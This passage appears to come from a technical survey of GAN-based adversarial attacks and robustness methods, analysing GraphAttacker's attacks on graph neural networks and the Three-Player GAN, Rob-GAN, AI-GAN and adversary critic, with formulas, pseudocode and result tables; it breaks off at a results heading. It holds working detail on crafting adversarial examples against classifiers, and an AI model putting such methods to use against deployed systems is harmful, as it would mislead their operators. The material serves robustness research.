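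AdvGAN's generator outputs a change to the image, so an output of zero leaves the image intact. GraphAttacker's generator instead outputs every link, so it first has to learn to reproduce the graph it is attacking. The reconstructor starts from random weights, and if these are small, every strength is close to 0.5. Roughly half of all possible links then appear in the first generated graph, whereas in Cora only about one pair of papers in 675 has a link.

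The attacker can let the generator change links, attributes or both, and also chooses which part of the graph the generator may change. A direct attack edits only the target node's links or attributes, an indirect attack edits only nearby nodes, and an unlimited attack may do either.

### Cutting out a subgraph

Generating a whole graph requires a very large similarity discriminator, because the discriminator takes the adjacency matrix as one long row of numbers and needs a separate weight between each entry and each hidden unit. With the 64 hidden units that Chen and colleagues settled on, it would need about 25 billion weights for the 19,717 nodes of Pubmed, another citation dataset, but only 160,000 for a subgraph of 50 nodes.

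GraphAttacker therefore works on a K-hop subgraph, made up of the target node and every node within $K$ links of it. On the three citation datasets, Chen and colleagues found that the subgraph had fewer than 50 nodes when $K$ was below 3, which they considered too little information. At $K = 5$ the subgraph covered more than 10% of the original graph, and they did not increase $K$ further.

They then add nodes picked at random from other classes, equal to 20% of the subgraph's size. They say this is to keep the subgraph from being too concentrated in a few classes. It probably matters a great deal for the attack, since papers tend to cite papers on the same subject. A paper on neural networks may have hardly any papers on other subjects around it, and without the added nodes the generator could only rearrange citations within the same field. For attacks that have to preserve similarity, Chen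 and colleagues instead add only nodes that are very similar to the target node.

After an attack succeeds on the subgraph, the attacker puts the altered subgraph back into the full graph, where the attack may fail. In tests at different attack scales, direct attacks had the highest success rate and changed the fewest links. As the generator was allowed to edit more distant links, the success rate fell and the number of changes rose. Chen and colleagues think that distant links affect the target node differently in the subgraph and in the full graph. This is plausible because nodes at the edge of the subgraph have lost their outside links, so each remaining link has more influence than it does in the full graph. A two-layer GCN also makes little use of anything more than two links away.

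### The four training steps

Let $g$ be the original subgraph, $g'$ the rounded generated one and $\tilde{g}'$ its continuous version. The similarity discriminator $D_S$, an ordinary network with one hidden layer, estimates the probability that a subgraph is the original. $D_A^c$ is the attack discriminator's confidence that the target node belongs to class $c$. The true class is $y$, and the wrong class the attacker wants is $t$. Chen and colleagues alternate between four updates, holding the other player in each formula fixed.

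1. The similarity discriminator learns to separate original from generated subgraphs:
$$\max_{D_S} \; \mathbb{E}[\log D_S(g)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D_S(g'))]$$

2. The generator learns to make its subgraphs pass as original:
$$\min_{G} \; \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D_S(g'))]$$

3. The attack discriminator learns to give the true class high confidence on original subgraphs and low confidence on generated ones:
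$$\max_{D_A} \; \mathbb{E}[\log D_A^{y}(g)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D_A^{y}(g'))]$$

4. The generator learns to raise the attack discriminator's confidence in the wrong class:
$$\min_{G} \; \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D_A^{t}(\tilde{g}'))]$$

As written, the generator's update through the similarity discriminator would have no effect, because it uses the rounded subgraph and rounding blocks the gradient. The update does have an effect in the experiments, so the code probably uses the continuous subgraph here too, or approximates the derivative of the rounding step.

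In plain pseudocode, the full procedure is:

```
train the target model on the original graph
train the feature extractor and compute Z
start the reconstructor from random weights

for each training round:
    repeat k_SD times:
        generate a graph
        update the similarity discriminator
    repeat k_MAG times:
        update the generator through the similarity discriminator
    repeat k_AD times:
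        update the attack discriminator
        generate a new graph
        update the generator through the attack discriminator
    generate a new graph
    if it fools the target and stays within the limits:
        stop

return the last generated graph
```

Chen and colleagues put the similarity updates first because they want the generated graphs to resemble the original before the generator looks for effective changes.

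The procedure takes a single target instance, starts the reconstructor from random weights and stops at the first successful attack. The matrix $W_A$ also has one column for each node, so a reconstructor built for a 40-node subgraph cannot produce one with 60 nodes. As the pseudocode stands, an attacker has to train a new generator for each target node. GraphAttacker is therefore closer to the searches that start from scratch on every input, and it loses the speed that made AdvGAN's generator attractive.

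The similarity discriminator's job changes as well. In AdvGAN it compares altered digits with thousands of real ones, but in an attack on one node, the only real example is the original subgraph. The discriminator can learn how generated subgraphs differ from that one, but it cannot learn what realistic graphs look like in general, so in effect it is a trained measure of distance from one particular graph. Its input also changes if the same graph's nodes are listed in a different order.

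### What the attack discriminator learns

The two discriminators' objectives have the same form, but the attack discriminator's uses confidence in the true class where the similarity discriminator's uses the probability of being original. Suppose the target node is a paper on neural networks and the attack discriminator gives that class 90% confidence on a generated subgraph. The term for generated subgraphs is then $\log(1 - 0.9)$, or about −2.3. At 10% confidence it would be $\log(1 - 0.1)$, or about −0.1. Training maximises this term, so it pushes the confidence down.

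Adversarial training would raise it. The attack discriminator instead learns to give the correct label only when the graph has not been attacked. The paper's pseudocode repeats the formula with the same sign, so a misprint is unlikely.

The attack discriminator learns to assign every generated subgraph to the wrong class, including those that the target still classifies correctly. Its objective contains no output from the target, so it does not imitate the target as the surrogate in AdvGAN's dynamic distillation does. In this version, only the check at the end of each round uses the target's output.

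Chen and colleagues describe the game as non-cooperative, which seems inconsistent with this objective. The inconsistency is clearest on a dataset with only two classes, such as Pol.Blogs, a network of 1,490 political blogs. With two classes, confidence in the wrong class is one minus confidence in the true class. On a generated graph, the attack discriminator's and the generator's updates both raise confidence in the wrong class, so the two players are working together. The generator also has contradictory goals, since it has to make its graph look original to the similarity discriminator and generated to the attack discriminator.

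Training the attack discriminator in this way may still be useful. The generator minimises $\log(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the confidence in the wrong class. The gradient with respect to the raw score for that class is proportional to $p$, so the feedback is fifty times weaker at 1% confidence than at 50%. A classifier that is confidently right would therefore give the generator very little feedback. Lowering its confidence in the true class raises its combined confidence in the other classes, which usually strengthens the feedback. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same problem of weak feedback in ordinary GANs and recommended a different loss for the generator. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this, but their method could also use that loss.

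The attack discriminator's objective causes a problem when the generator gets very good at imitating the original graph. If $g'$ and $g$ were identical, the attack discriminator would maximise $\log p_y + \log(1 - p_y)$, where $p_y$ is its confidence in the true class. This sum is largest at $p_y = 1/2$, so the attack discriminator would give the correct class only 50% confidence on the unaltered graph. That would make it a worse classifier and probably a worse guide to the target model's mistakes.

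### Using the finished target instead

When the target model's structure is unavailable, Chen and colleagues use the trained target model in place of the attack discriminator. They then train only the generator and the similarity discriminator, as in the white-box form of AdvGAN. The generator's feedback comes directly from the target model, so its training cannot be misled by a substitute that overstates how well the attacks work.

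Chen and colleagues say that this version needs only the target's confidence scores, with no knowledge of its structure or parameters. In NIST's terms, that would make it a score-based black-box attack. But updating the generator requires the derivative of those scores with respect to the links, which the scores alone do not provide. An attacker could estimate the derivative from queries, if the target accepts links of fractional strength, or could switch to reinforcement learning. The method's description includes neither, so it is unclear how the generator learns from confidence scores alone.

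### Limits checked after generation

Unlike AdvGAN's training objective, GraphAttacker's does not penalise large changes. Chen and colleagues argue that a penalty guides the generator but cannot guarantee that an example stays within a limit. Instead, they check whether each generated graph stays within the limit and continue training if it does not. They report success rates separately for three limits.

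The attack budget is the number of changed links and attributes. For links, Chen and colleagues cap it at 5% of the total. If the total means all links in the original graph, as their notation suggests, the cap on Cora is 271 changes. The average paper in Cora has four links, so an attack on a single paper could replace its whole neighbourhood many times over. The budget is therefore a very weak limit, although successful attacks usually need far fewer changes.

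The degree limit comes from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), which introduced the attack NETTACK. A node's degree is its number of links. In many networks most nodes have a low degree and a few have a very high one, and an attack that noticeably changes this pattern might attract attention. A statistical test compares the hypothesis that the degrees in the original and altered graphs follow the same distribution with the hypothesis that each graph has its own. The test statistic must stay below 0.004. The limit applies to the graph as a whole, so meeting it is only weak evidence that a particular new link makes sense.

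Chen and colleagues designed the third limit, the similarity modification ratio, to deal with implausible links. They represent each node by its row in $Z$ and measure the similarity of two nodes by the cosine of the angle between their rows. In the datasets they examined, more than 90% of linked pairs had a similarity above 0.9, according to the text, or above 0.8, according to a figure caption. A link between two very different nodes would therefore look suspicious. Let $\bar{s}$ be the average similarity between the target node and its neighbours before the attack, and $\bar{s}'$ the average afterwards. Allowing for what look like misplaced symbols in the printed formula, the ratio is

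$$\text{SMR} = \frac{\bar{s} - \bar{s}'}{\bar{s}}$$

and it has to stay below 0.05. Suppose a paper has four neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.95. If the attacker adds a link to a paper with a similarity of 0.2 and the other values do not change, the average falls to 0.80 and the ratio is about 0.16, which is too high. A link to a paper with a similarity of 0.9 gives a ratio of about 0.01 and passes.

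This limit probably excludes the most effective links. The easiest way to make a paper on neural networks look like one on genetic algorithms is to link it to papers on genetic algorithms. But the similarity scores come from a feature extractor with the same design as the node classifier, so papers on different subjects will probably get low scores.

### How many steps each player gets

Chen and colleagues tested how the number of updates affects direct attacks on subgraphs with $K = 3$. They fixed $k_{MAG}$, the number of generator updates through the similarity discriminator, at 10 per round and varied the other two counts.

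With the attack part switched off ($k_{AD} = 0$), more updates to the similarity discriminator lowered both the success rate and the number of changed links. The generator was learning to reproduce the original, and a close copy seldom causes an error. Any success was accidental, because nothing rewarded the generator for fooling the target. This test gives clearer evidence for the similarity discriminator than the AdvGAN ablation did, because it measures the size of the change as well as the success rate.

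Chen and colleagues then held $k_{SD}$ at 10 and raised $k_{AD}$, which increased the success rate. They considered the rate satisfactory at $k_{AD} = 10$, where attacks changed fewer than ten links on average. Raising $k_{AD}$ further improved success on Pol.Blogs slightly but greatly increased the number of changes. They therefore settled on a ratio of 1:1:1, but at these settings the generator gets twice as many updates as either discriminator, because it trains 10 times through each of them.

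These tests cannot show whether updating the attack discriminator helps. In the pseudocode, $k_{AD}$ sets both the number of updates to the attack discriminator and the number of updates to the generator through it, so setting it to zero removes the attack loss altogether. A test of whether the updates help would need to compare a frozen attack discriminator with one that learns, giving the generator the same number of updates in both cases.

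Chen and colleagues also tested a plain GAN as a baseline, rounding its output in the same way. It succeeded less than 10% of the time despite changing an extremely large number of links. They conclude that an ordinary GAN is unsuitable for attacking graphs, as one would expect without target feedback. However, the plain GAN also lacked GraphAttacker's other components, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attack discriminator.

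### Results on node classification

Chen and colleagues chose 20 target nodes from each class, 140 in total for Cora and 40 for Pol.Blogs. For each target, they generated up to 20 adversarial examples, stopping at the first one that fooled the model and counting that target as a success. AdvGAN's success rates come from one attempt per image, so the two sets of rates are not comparable. The pseudocode generates one graph at the end of each round, so the 20 examples could come from 20 rounds of a single training run or from 20 separate runs.

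They attacked a GCN and two older methods, DeepWalk and LINE, which learn a list of numbers for each node from the links around it. The baselines included these attacks:

- DICE removes some of the target node's links at random and adds random links to nodes of other classes. The total number of changes equals the number of links the node had at the start.
- NETTACK searches for changes to links and attributes while preserving the degree distribution and the usual combinations of attributes.
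- IG-JSMA uses integrated gradients, which give a better estimate of what happens when a whole link appears or disappears.
- SGA computes simplified gradients on a subgraph, which makes it practical for large graphs.

The table gives the average success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, DeepWalk | Cora, LINE | Pol.Blogs, GCN | Pol.Blogs, DeepWalk | Pol.Blogs, LINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
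| GraphAttacker, budget limit | 98.41 | 96.02 | 96.75 | 89.99 | 87.45 | 88.47 |
| GraphAttacker, degree limit | 92.43 | 91.47 | 90.54 | 83.33 | 79.49 | 81.74 |
| GraphAttacker, similarity limit | 78.26 | 78.61 | 77.25 | 51.28 | 47.41 | 48.67 |
| IG-JSMA | 97.64 | 94.74 | 94.74 | 89.14 | 85.47 | 88.13 |
| SGA | 94.74 | 94.06 | 95.04 | 86.68 | 86.04 | 86.44 |
| NETTACK | 91.04 | 92.64 | 94.44 | 82.97 | 75.41 | 76.35 |
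| DICE | 52.36 | 91.84 | 85.47 | 50.27 | 64.52 | 66.74 |

Under the budget limit, GraphAttacker has the highest rate in every column, but its lead over the best baseline is only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals, and GraphAttacker's overlaps the runner-up's in every column. Against the GCN on Cora, for example, GraphAttacker scored 98.41 ± 1.59 and IG-JSMA scored 97.64 ± 1.56. The results show that a trained generator can match a good gradient-based search on these graphs, but not that it is better.

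NETTACK has to preserve the degree distribution, so the fairest comparison is with GraphAttacker under the degree limit. On Pol.Blogs, GraphAttacker leads against all three models, by 0.4 to 5.4 points. On Cora, it leads by 1.4 points against the GCN but trails by 1.2 points against DeepWalk and 3.9 against LINE. NETTACK, which trains no generator, therefore does about as well on Cora.

Compared with the budget limit, the similarity limit lowers success against the GCN by 20 points on Cora and 39 points on Pol.Blogs, while the degree limit lowers it by only 6 or 7 points on either. Pol.Blogs has only two classes, and its blogs have no attributes of their own, so there may be few nodes that are both similar to the target and useful for changing its label. A blog there also has about 26 links on average, compared with four for a paper in Cora, so changing any one link has less influence.

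The drop shows that the similarity discriminator does little to guarantee similarity. It is trained in every round to make the generated subgraph resemble the original, yet many of the attacks that succeed under the budget limit evidently connect unusually different nodes. Examples count as adversarial only if they pass checks after training, and the generator gets no gradient from those checks. A generator that learned directly from the similarity ratio might do better under that limit.

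Some of these targets are easy to fool. DICE, which has no trained components, fooled DeepWalk on Cora 91.84% of the time, compared with 96.02% for GraphAttacker. The GCN was much more resistant to random changes, and the more sophisticated attacks had a real advantage against it.

The baselines were also not all measured in the same way. Chen and colleagues used the originally reported figures for each attack where they could and ran the released code only for missing results. NETTACK's original test used a different mix of targets. It consisted of the 10 nodes that the model classified most clearly, the 10 that it only just classified correctly, and 20 random ones, according to *Introduction to Graph Attack with Examples*, part of the documentation for DeepRobust, a software library for testing such attacks. Chen and colleagues describe their own selection only by class. If it included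 nodes that the model already misclassified, those would raise the success rate without any effective attack. The leading methods differ by only one or two points, so such details could change their ranking.

### Other tasks and defended targets

To attack a different task, Chen and colleagues keep the generator and similarity discriminator but replace the attack discriminator with a model for that task. In graph classification, the model gives one label to a whole graph, such as a protein. The datasets contain many small graphs, averaging 39 nodes in the protein collection PROTEINS and 30 in NCI1, so the attacker can generate a complete graph without cutting out a subgraph. However, changing a protein's links may turn it into something else.

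Chen and colleagues had no competing attack to compare with on graph classification. They explain that most existing attacks either corrupt the training data, which is a different kind of attack, or work only against one type of model. They nevertheless claim state-of-the-art performance on this task in their abstract. Without a competing attack in the comparison, their results show only that the attack works.

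In link prediction, the model estimates whether each pair of nodes should have a link. The attack discriminator now outputs a matrix of confidences, but the four training steps stay the same. The datasets include networks of Facebook users, interacting proteins and scientists who have worked together. The baselines are DICE and IGA; IGA repeatedly flips the link with the largest gradient.

GraphAttacker uses one training procedure for three tasks, but the attacker still has to know the task to choose an attack discriminator. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, published in 2023, removes that requirement. Its attack, TANDIS, is designed to distort the target node's neighbourhood as much as possible, on the assumption that this will harm the model's performance whatever its task. It uses reinforcement learning to pick the changes because finding the best ones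 exactly is computationally intractable. The paper reports that TANDIS substantially reduces prediction performance even though the attacker knows neither the task nor the model.

Chen and colleagues also attacked models that had gone through adversarial training, and they report that GraphAttacker remained state-of-the-art against them. A good ranking alone does not show how often an attack succeeds. AdvGAN, for example, outperformed most of its rivals on defended classifiers with success rates below 30%. The adversarial training also takes place before the game begins, and the target stays frozen while GraphAttacker trains.

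## Systems that also train a classifier: the Three-Player GAN, Rob-GAN, AI-GAN and the adversary critic

The four systems in this section train a classifier during the game, whereas GraphAttacker's target stays frozen. The Three-Player GAN uses a separate classifier that learns from the generator's most difficult images. Rob-GAN and AI-GAN give the discriminator a second output that classifies images and train it on adversarial examples. The adversary critic evaluates attacks computed from the classifier's own gradients.

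AI-GAN is an attack, like AdvGAN. The other three systems were designed mainly to produce better classifiers or image generators, so their papers report accuracy more often than attack success rates.

### The Three-Player GAN

In *A Three-Player GAN*, Vandenhende, De Brabandere and colleagues (2019) aimed to improve an image classifier when labelled images are scarce. Their generator produces a new image $x_g$ with a label $y_g$. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image-label pair is real. A separate classifier predicts the label from the image alone, with loss $L_C$.

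Each round of training updates the three networks in turn. In slightly tidied notation, the steps are:

1. The discriminator learns to tell real pairs from generated ones:
$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x, y)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(x_g, y_g))]$$

2. The generator learns to produce images that pass as real and that the classifier gets wrong:
$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(x_g, y_g))] - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}[L_C(x_g, y_g)]$$

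3. The classifier learns to label its training images correctly:
$$\min_C \; \mathbb{E}[L_C(x, y)]$$

The batches in the third step mix real images, images from the current generator and images from a saved copy of the initial generator. The saved copy is meant to stop the classifier from forgetting examples that were difficult early on. Vandenhende and colleagues pretrain the generator and the discriminator as an ordinary GAN with labels.

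The weight $\lambda$ sets how much difficulty counts relative to realism. The printed formula gives negative values throughout, which would reward easy images, so it is probably a misprint. The likely intended version is

$$\lambda = w_c \left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-10p}} - 1\right)$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed and $w_c$ is 0.1. The weight then starts at 0, reaches about 0.05 after a tenth of the training and is close to 0.1 from the halfway point. Vandenhende and colleagues chose a small $w_c$ so that realism would take priority over difficulty.

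### When the hardest image has the wrong label

The generator can put wrongly labelled images into the classifier's training data. Suppose it has to produce a stop sign, and the image looks exactly like a speed-limit sign but still has the label "stop". The classifier's loss would be very high because it would correctly call the image a speed-limit sign, and the third step would then train it to answer "stop". AdvGAN's generator can also turn a 3 into a convincing 8, but its target model is frozen, so the image doesn't change it.

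The main protection is that the discriminator receives the label. Real speed-limit signs are never labeled "stop" in the training data, so the discriminator can learn to reject such pairs. The small weight on difficulty and the real images in each of the classifier's batches also help.

These protections are weakest where the classes overlap. In a toy experiment, Vandenhende and colleagues drew points from two overlapping clouds, one for each class, and the generator learned to place its points in the overlap. They take this as a sign that the method works, since those points are hard to classify. But no classifier can be reliably right there, and the generated labels may be misleading. Suppose that at some location 30% of real points belong to class A and 70% to class B. A good classifier predicts B, so the generator raises the classifier's loss by placing A points there, but not B points.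 A classifier trained on the result could learn that A is the more common class there. The discriminator penalises the surplus of A points, but the generator may still gain from producing some.

The paper reports no check of whether the generated traffic signs match their labels. The accuracy results give some indirect evidence.

### Results on traffic signs

CURE-TSR is a dataset of 14 kinds of traffic sign. Vandenhende and colleagues used simulated images in clear weather and at three levels each of snow, rain and darkness, with 100 training images per class for each condition. Many of these images are successive views from a camera approaching the same sign, so the training set contains few distinct scenes. The table gives the classifier's test accuracy in per cent.

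| Training method | Generated images only | Real images included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Not applicable | 83.38 |
| GAN with labels | 77.08 | 83.23 |
| Auxiliary classifier GAN | Not reported | 79.23 |
| Three-Player GAN | 79.83 | 85.41 |

An auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN) uses one network as both discriminator and classifier, and its generator learns to produce images that are easy to classify. The AC-GAN did worse than the ordinary classifier.

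Adding images from the ordinary GAN with labels did not help either, so extra data alone does not explain the Three-Player GAN's gain of two percentage points. The gain probably comes from the reward for difficult images. Few of these images seem to have had wrong labels, because many wrong labels should have made a classifier trained only on generated images less accurate, and its accuracy rose from 77.08% to 79.83%. However, the paper gives only one figure for each method, and differences of two or three points could be partly due to chance.

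Vandenhende and colleagues also describe the resulting classifier as more robust. They measured its accuracy on the dataset's test images but did not attack it, so their results do not show that it resists adversarial examples.

### Rob-GAN

In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) call their system a three-player game between a generator, a discriminator and an adversarial attacker. The attacker is PGD, the gradient search described earlier, which has no parameters to train. As in an AC-GAN, the discriminator has one output that estimates whether an image is real and another that predicts its class. The same network is therefore both the similarity discriminator and the model under attack.

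Let $\tilde{x}$ be a real image that PGD has altered and $x_g$ an image that the generator has produced from noise for class $y$. The training uses three quantities:

$$\mathcal{L}_S = \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{real} \mid \tilde{x})] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{fake} \mid x_g)]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{C1} = \mathbb{E}[\log P(y \mid \tilde{x})], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{C2} = \mathbb{E}[\log P(y \mid x_g)]$$

The discriminator maximises $\mathcal{L}_S + \mathcal{L}_{C1}$, and the generator maximises $\mathcal{L}_{C2} - \mathcal{L}_S$. In a standard AC-GAN, the discriminator also learns to classify generated images. Liu and Hsieh removed that term from the discriminator's objective because early generated images can be so poor that classifying them gives the discriminator useless gradients.

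Rob-GAN rewards its generator when the discriminator recognises the intended class, unlike the Three-Player GAN, which rewards its generator for misclassifications. Rob-GAN's generator is trained to fool the discriminator only about whether an image is real, and PGD produces all the adversarial examples.

Training alternates between the generator and the discriminator, and PGD perturbs each batch of real images before the discriminator receives it. Afterwards, Liu and Hsieh fine-tune the discriminator as a classifier for a few steps. In this stage PGD perturbs both real and generated images, and the real-or-fake output no longer matters.

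#### Robustness of the classifier

Ordinary adversarial training makes a network robust around its training images but much less so around new ones. Liu and Hsieh measured how sharply a network's loss changed with its input during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. This sensitivity settled at a low level on the training images but kept growing on the test images. To fix this, they supply unlimited generated images, so that the network also learns to resist attacks in the gaps between the real ones.

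They justify this by noting that an ideal GAN reproduces the true distribution of images. But their generator learns from the same limited training set as the classifier, and would add nothing if it copied that set perfectly. The method depends on the generator producing plausible new images, which theory does not guarantee.

The best-known result, from the paper's introduction, is that a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 reached 36.4% accuracy "under a strong adversarial attack", compared with 29.6% with ordinary adversarial training. The introduction does not specify the attack's strength. The main results do, as the largest permitted change to a pixel on a scale from −1 to 1, so a limit of 0.08 equals 0.04 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

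| Dataset | Limit | Adversarial training | Rob-GAN, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No attack | 81.45 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 69.15 | 70.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 53.74 | 57.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 23.58 | 30.25 |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | No attack | 20.05 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0.01 | 18.3 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0.02 | 12.52 | 19.1 |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0.03 | 8.32 | 13.7 |

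If the figures in the introduction come from the same experiment, the limit was probably about 0.07, since both figures are roughly where a limit of 0.07 would fall between the results for 0.04 and 0.08.

On CIFAR-10, the two methods are about equally accurate without an attack, and Rob-GAN's lead grows as the attack gets stronger, which is good evidence of added robustness against PGD. The results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are harder to interpret because Rob-GAN is already 12 points ahead without an attack. Its classifier is more accurate there, but at the 0.03 limit both networks keep about 42% of their original accuracy.

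These results date from 2018, and Liu and Hsieh expected other gradient-based attacks to give the same results as PGD. But in the MNIST challenge, a later attack lowered accuracy further than even 50 restarts of PGD. Accuracy under PGD is therefore only an upper limit on a network's accuracy under attack. A stronger attack would probably lower the accuracies in both columns of the table and could change the gap between them.

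#### Speed of GAN training

Rob-GAN is also meant to speed up the generator's training. Let $L_D$ be the most that the discriminator's output can change per unit of change in the image, and $L_G$ the most that the image can change per unit of change in the generator's weights $w$. To move the discriminator's output from near 0 to near 1, the generator needs an update that satisfies

$$1 \lesssim L_D L_G \, \lVert w^{t+1} - w^t \rVert$$

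If the discriminator is very sensitive, $L_D$ is large and a tiny update can fool it. Liu and Hsieh argue that the generator then learns slowly, because it keeps exploiting small weaknesses and does not have to improve its images. Adversarial training makes the discriminator less sensitive near real images, so fooling it takes larger updates. The inequality gives only a minimum size for the update, not its direction, so it does not prove that training will be faster.

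The experiments support the claim better. Liu and Hsieh compared Rob-GAN with SN-GAN, a leading image generator at the time, on the 143 ImageNet classes. They used the Inception score, which rates generated images by how recognisable and varied they are to a trained classifier. At a resolution of 64 pixels, Rob-GAN exceeded SN-GAN's score of 11.5 within 25 epochs (passes through the training data). At 128 pixels, it exceeded SN-GAN's score of 28.2 within 50 epochs.

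According to the introduction, adding the attacker speeds up training by 3 to 7 times. The paper's graphs measure progress in epochs, however, and each epoch takes longer with PGD because every step of the search needs another forward and backward pass. A ten-step search would require roughly eleven times as much computation for the discriminator's work on real images. The saving in computing time must therefore be smaller than the saving in epochs, and may be zero.

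*Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN* (2021) describes ATGAN, a later system whose generator defends against attacks by trying to turn adversarial images back into clean ones. A discriminator with two outputs then classifies the result. PGD attacks the two networks together as if they were a single classifier, so the attack takes the clean-up step into account.

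### AI-GAN

*AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses a classifying discriminator to strengthen an attack. It keeps AdvGAN's frozen target model $f$ but gives the generator the wrong label $t$ as an input, so one generator can attack towards any class, unlike AdvGAN's.

The discriminator has one output that separates clean images from altered ones and another that classifies them. It trains on the generator's images, $x_{\text{pert}} = x + G(x, t)$, and on images $x_{\text{adv}}$ from a PGD attacker that takes seven steps. Let $\mathcal{L}_S$ measure how well the discriminator separates clean from altered images, with subscripts $D$ and $f$ for the discriminator's and the target's class probabilities. The two objectives are:

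$$\max_D \; \mathcal{L}_S + \mathbb{E}[\log P_D(y \mid x_{\text{adv}})] + \mathbb{E}[\log P_D(y \mid x_{\text{pert}})]$$

$$\max_G \; \mathbb{E}[\log P_f(t \mid x_{\text{pert}})] + \mathbb{E}[\log P_D(t \mid x_{\text{pert}})] - \mathcal{L}_S$$

Each round samples images and random wrong labels, updates the generator, and then updates the discriminator.

The discriminator trains its class output on adversarial examples from both PGD and the generator, so it can learn to resist changes that fool it. The generator also attacks the target model, which is frozen and cannot adapt. The attack success rate counts only attacks that fool the target model.

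Bai and colleagues expect the adapting classifier to strengthen the generator's attacks and stabilise training. But it also gives the generator a second network to fool, which could make it less effective against the real target. Training AI-GAN without the class output, or without the PGD attacker, would show which effect is larger. Neither *AI-GAN* nor the longer *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* reports such an ablation. The system also pretrains part of its generator to extract useful features from unlabelled images, but neither paper measures the effect.

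#### Targeted success rates

The table compares AI-GAN's average success rates, in per cent, with those in the original AdvGAN paper. Bai and colleagues' MNIST model B appears to be AdvGAN's model C. Both papers use the same size limits.

| Target | AI-GAN, white-box | AdvGAN, semi-whitebox | AI-GAN, black-box | AdvGAN, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 99.14 | 97.9 | 96.04 | 93.4 |
| MNIST B | 98.50 | 98.3 | 94.95 | 94.0 |
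| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 95.39 | 94.7 | 79.65 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet | 95.84 | 99.3 | 75.94 | 81.8 |

The AI-GAN papers list AdvGAN's ResNet figures on CIFAR-10 under the Wide ResNet, and vice versa. In the printed figures, AI-GAN does worse than AdvGAN on the ResNet and, with white-box access, better on the Wide ResNet. After correcting the swap, AI-GAN does slightly better on the ResNet and worse on the Wide ResNet in both settings. Overall, the two methods have similar success rates, and AI-GAN's clearest advantage is that it needs only one generator.

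That advantage matters more when there are many classes. An attacker using AdvGAN would need 100 generators to cover the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. In the longer paper, AI-GAN's average targeted success rate on CIFAR-100 was 90.48% against a ResNet20 and 87.76% against a ResNet32. On 50 classes from ImageNet, it was 92.9% against a ResNet18.

The longer paper also reports that PGD produced 1,000 attacks in 0.7 seconds, compared with under 0.01 seconds for AI-GAN. The speed of a trained generator therefore matters much less than a comparison with the three-hour optimisation-based search suggests.

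#### Defended targets

Bai and colleagues also generated attacks against undefended models and tested them on adversarially trained versions of those models. AI-GAN had the highest success rate in 7 of 12 combinations of model and defence. Its rates ranged from 10.7% to 23.9% on MNIST and from 9.6% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 figures may represent almost no successful attacks. In the black-box tests, Carlini and Wagner's attack scored between 10.01% and 10.32% on all four models. That may be the rate for unchanged images, as with AdvGAN's static distillation. If the same rate applies to the defended CIFAR-10 models, AI-GAN barely exceeded it. But some other attacks scored close to zero on those models, so the tests may have measured success differently.

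Bai and colleagues also describe a two-stage version of AI-GAN, in which the attacker guides the generator only at first. On defended models, this version succeeded 17.7% to 45.7% of the time, compared with 9.0% to 29.3% for AdvGAN. These results look much stronger than those of the version without stages, but the CIFAR-10 target networks were different. The experiment also provides a separate test of AdvGAN, which fooled the undefended models 95.7% to 99.2% of the time.

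### The adversary critic

The Three-Player GAN tries to keep its difficult images from changing class. Matyasko and Chau (2018), in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, instead try to make a successful attack require a change of class. They train a classifier so that anyone who wants it to answer "8" has to produce an image that really looks like an 8, which would not be an adversarial example.

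Their system has no generator network. A fixed attack algorithm $A_f(x; t)$ alters an image $x$ until the classifier $f$ assigns it to class $t$ with a chosen confidence $C$. If $p_t(x)$ is the classifier's current confidence in that class, each step adds the change

$$r = \frac{\log C - \log p_t(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x \log p_t(x) \rVert^2} \, \nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

This is the shortest change that would reach confidence $C$ if $\log p_t$ were linear. For example, raising the confidence from 1% to 95% means raising its logarithm by about 4.55. If the gradient has length 2, the step has length 2.3. Because $\log p_t$ is curved, the algorithm repeats the step, up to five times during training. It usually targets the class with the nearest decision boundary and sets $C$ to the classifier's average confidence on real images.

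The adversary critic is a similarity discriminator with one output for each class. Output $D_k$ learns to separate real images of class $k$ from images of other classes that the attack has altered to look like class $k$ to the classifier:

$$\max_{D_k} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y=k}[\log D_k(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y \neq k}[\log(1 - D_k(A_f(x; k)))]$$

The classifier has to label real images correctly while its adversarial images fool the critic. With the sign adjusted to match the paper's description, its objective is

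$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}[L(f(x), y)] - \lambda \sum_k \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y \neq k}[\log D_k(A_f(x; k))]$$

Training alternates between the critic and the classifier. An additional penalty encourages the attack to be reversible, so that turning a 3 into an 8 and back gives an image close to the original.

The second term can train the classifier because the attack uses the classifier's gradients, so changing the classifier's weights changes the image that the attack produces. In effect, the classifier's weights also serve as the generator's weights. Matyasko and Chau send the critic's gradient back through every step of the attack, which requires second derivatives and more computation. Ordinary adversarial training treats each adversarial image as fixed and ignores how the weight update will change the next attack.

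#### Results on MNIST

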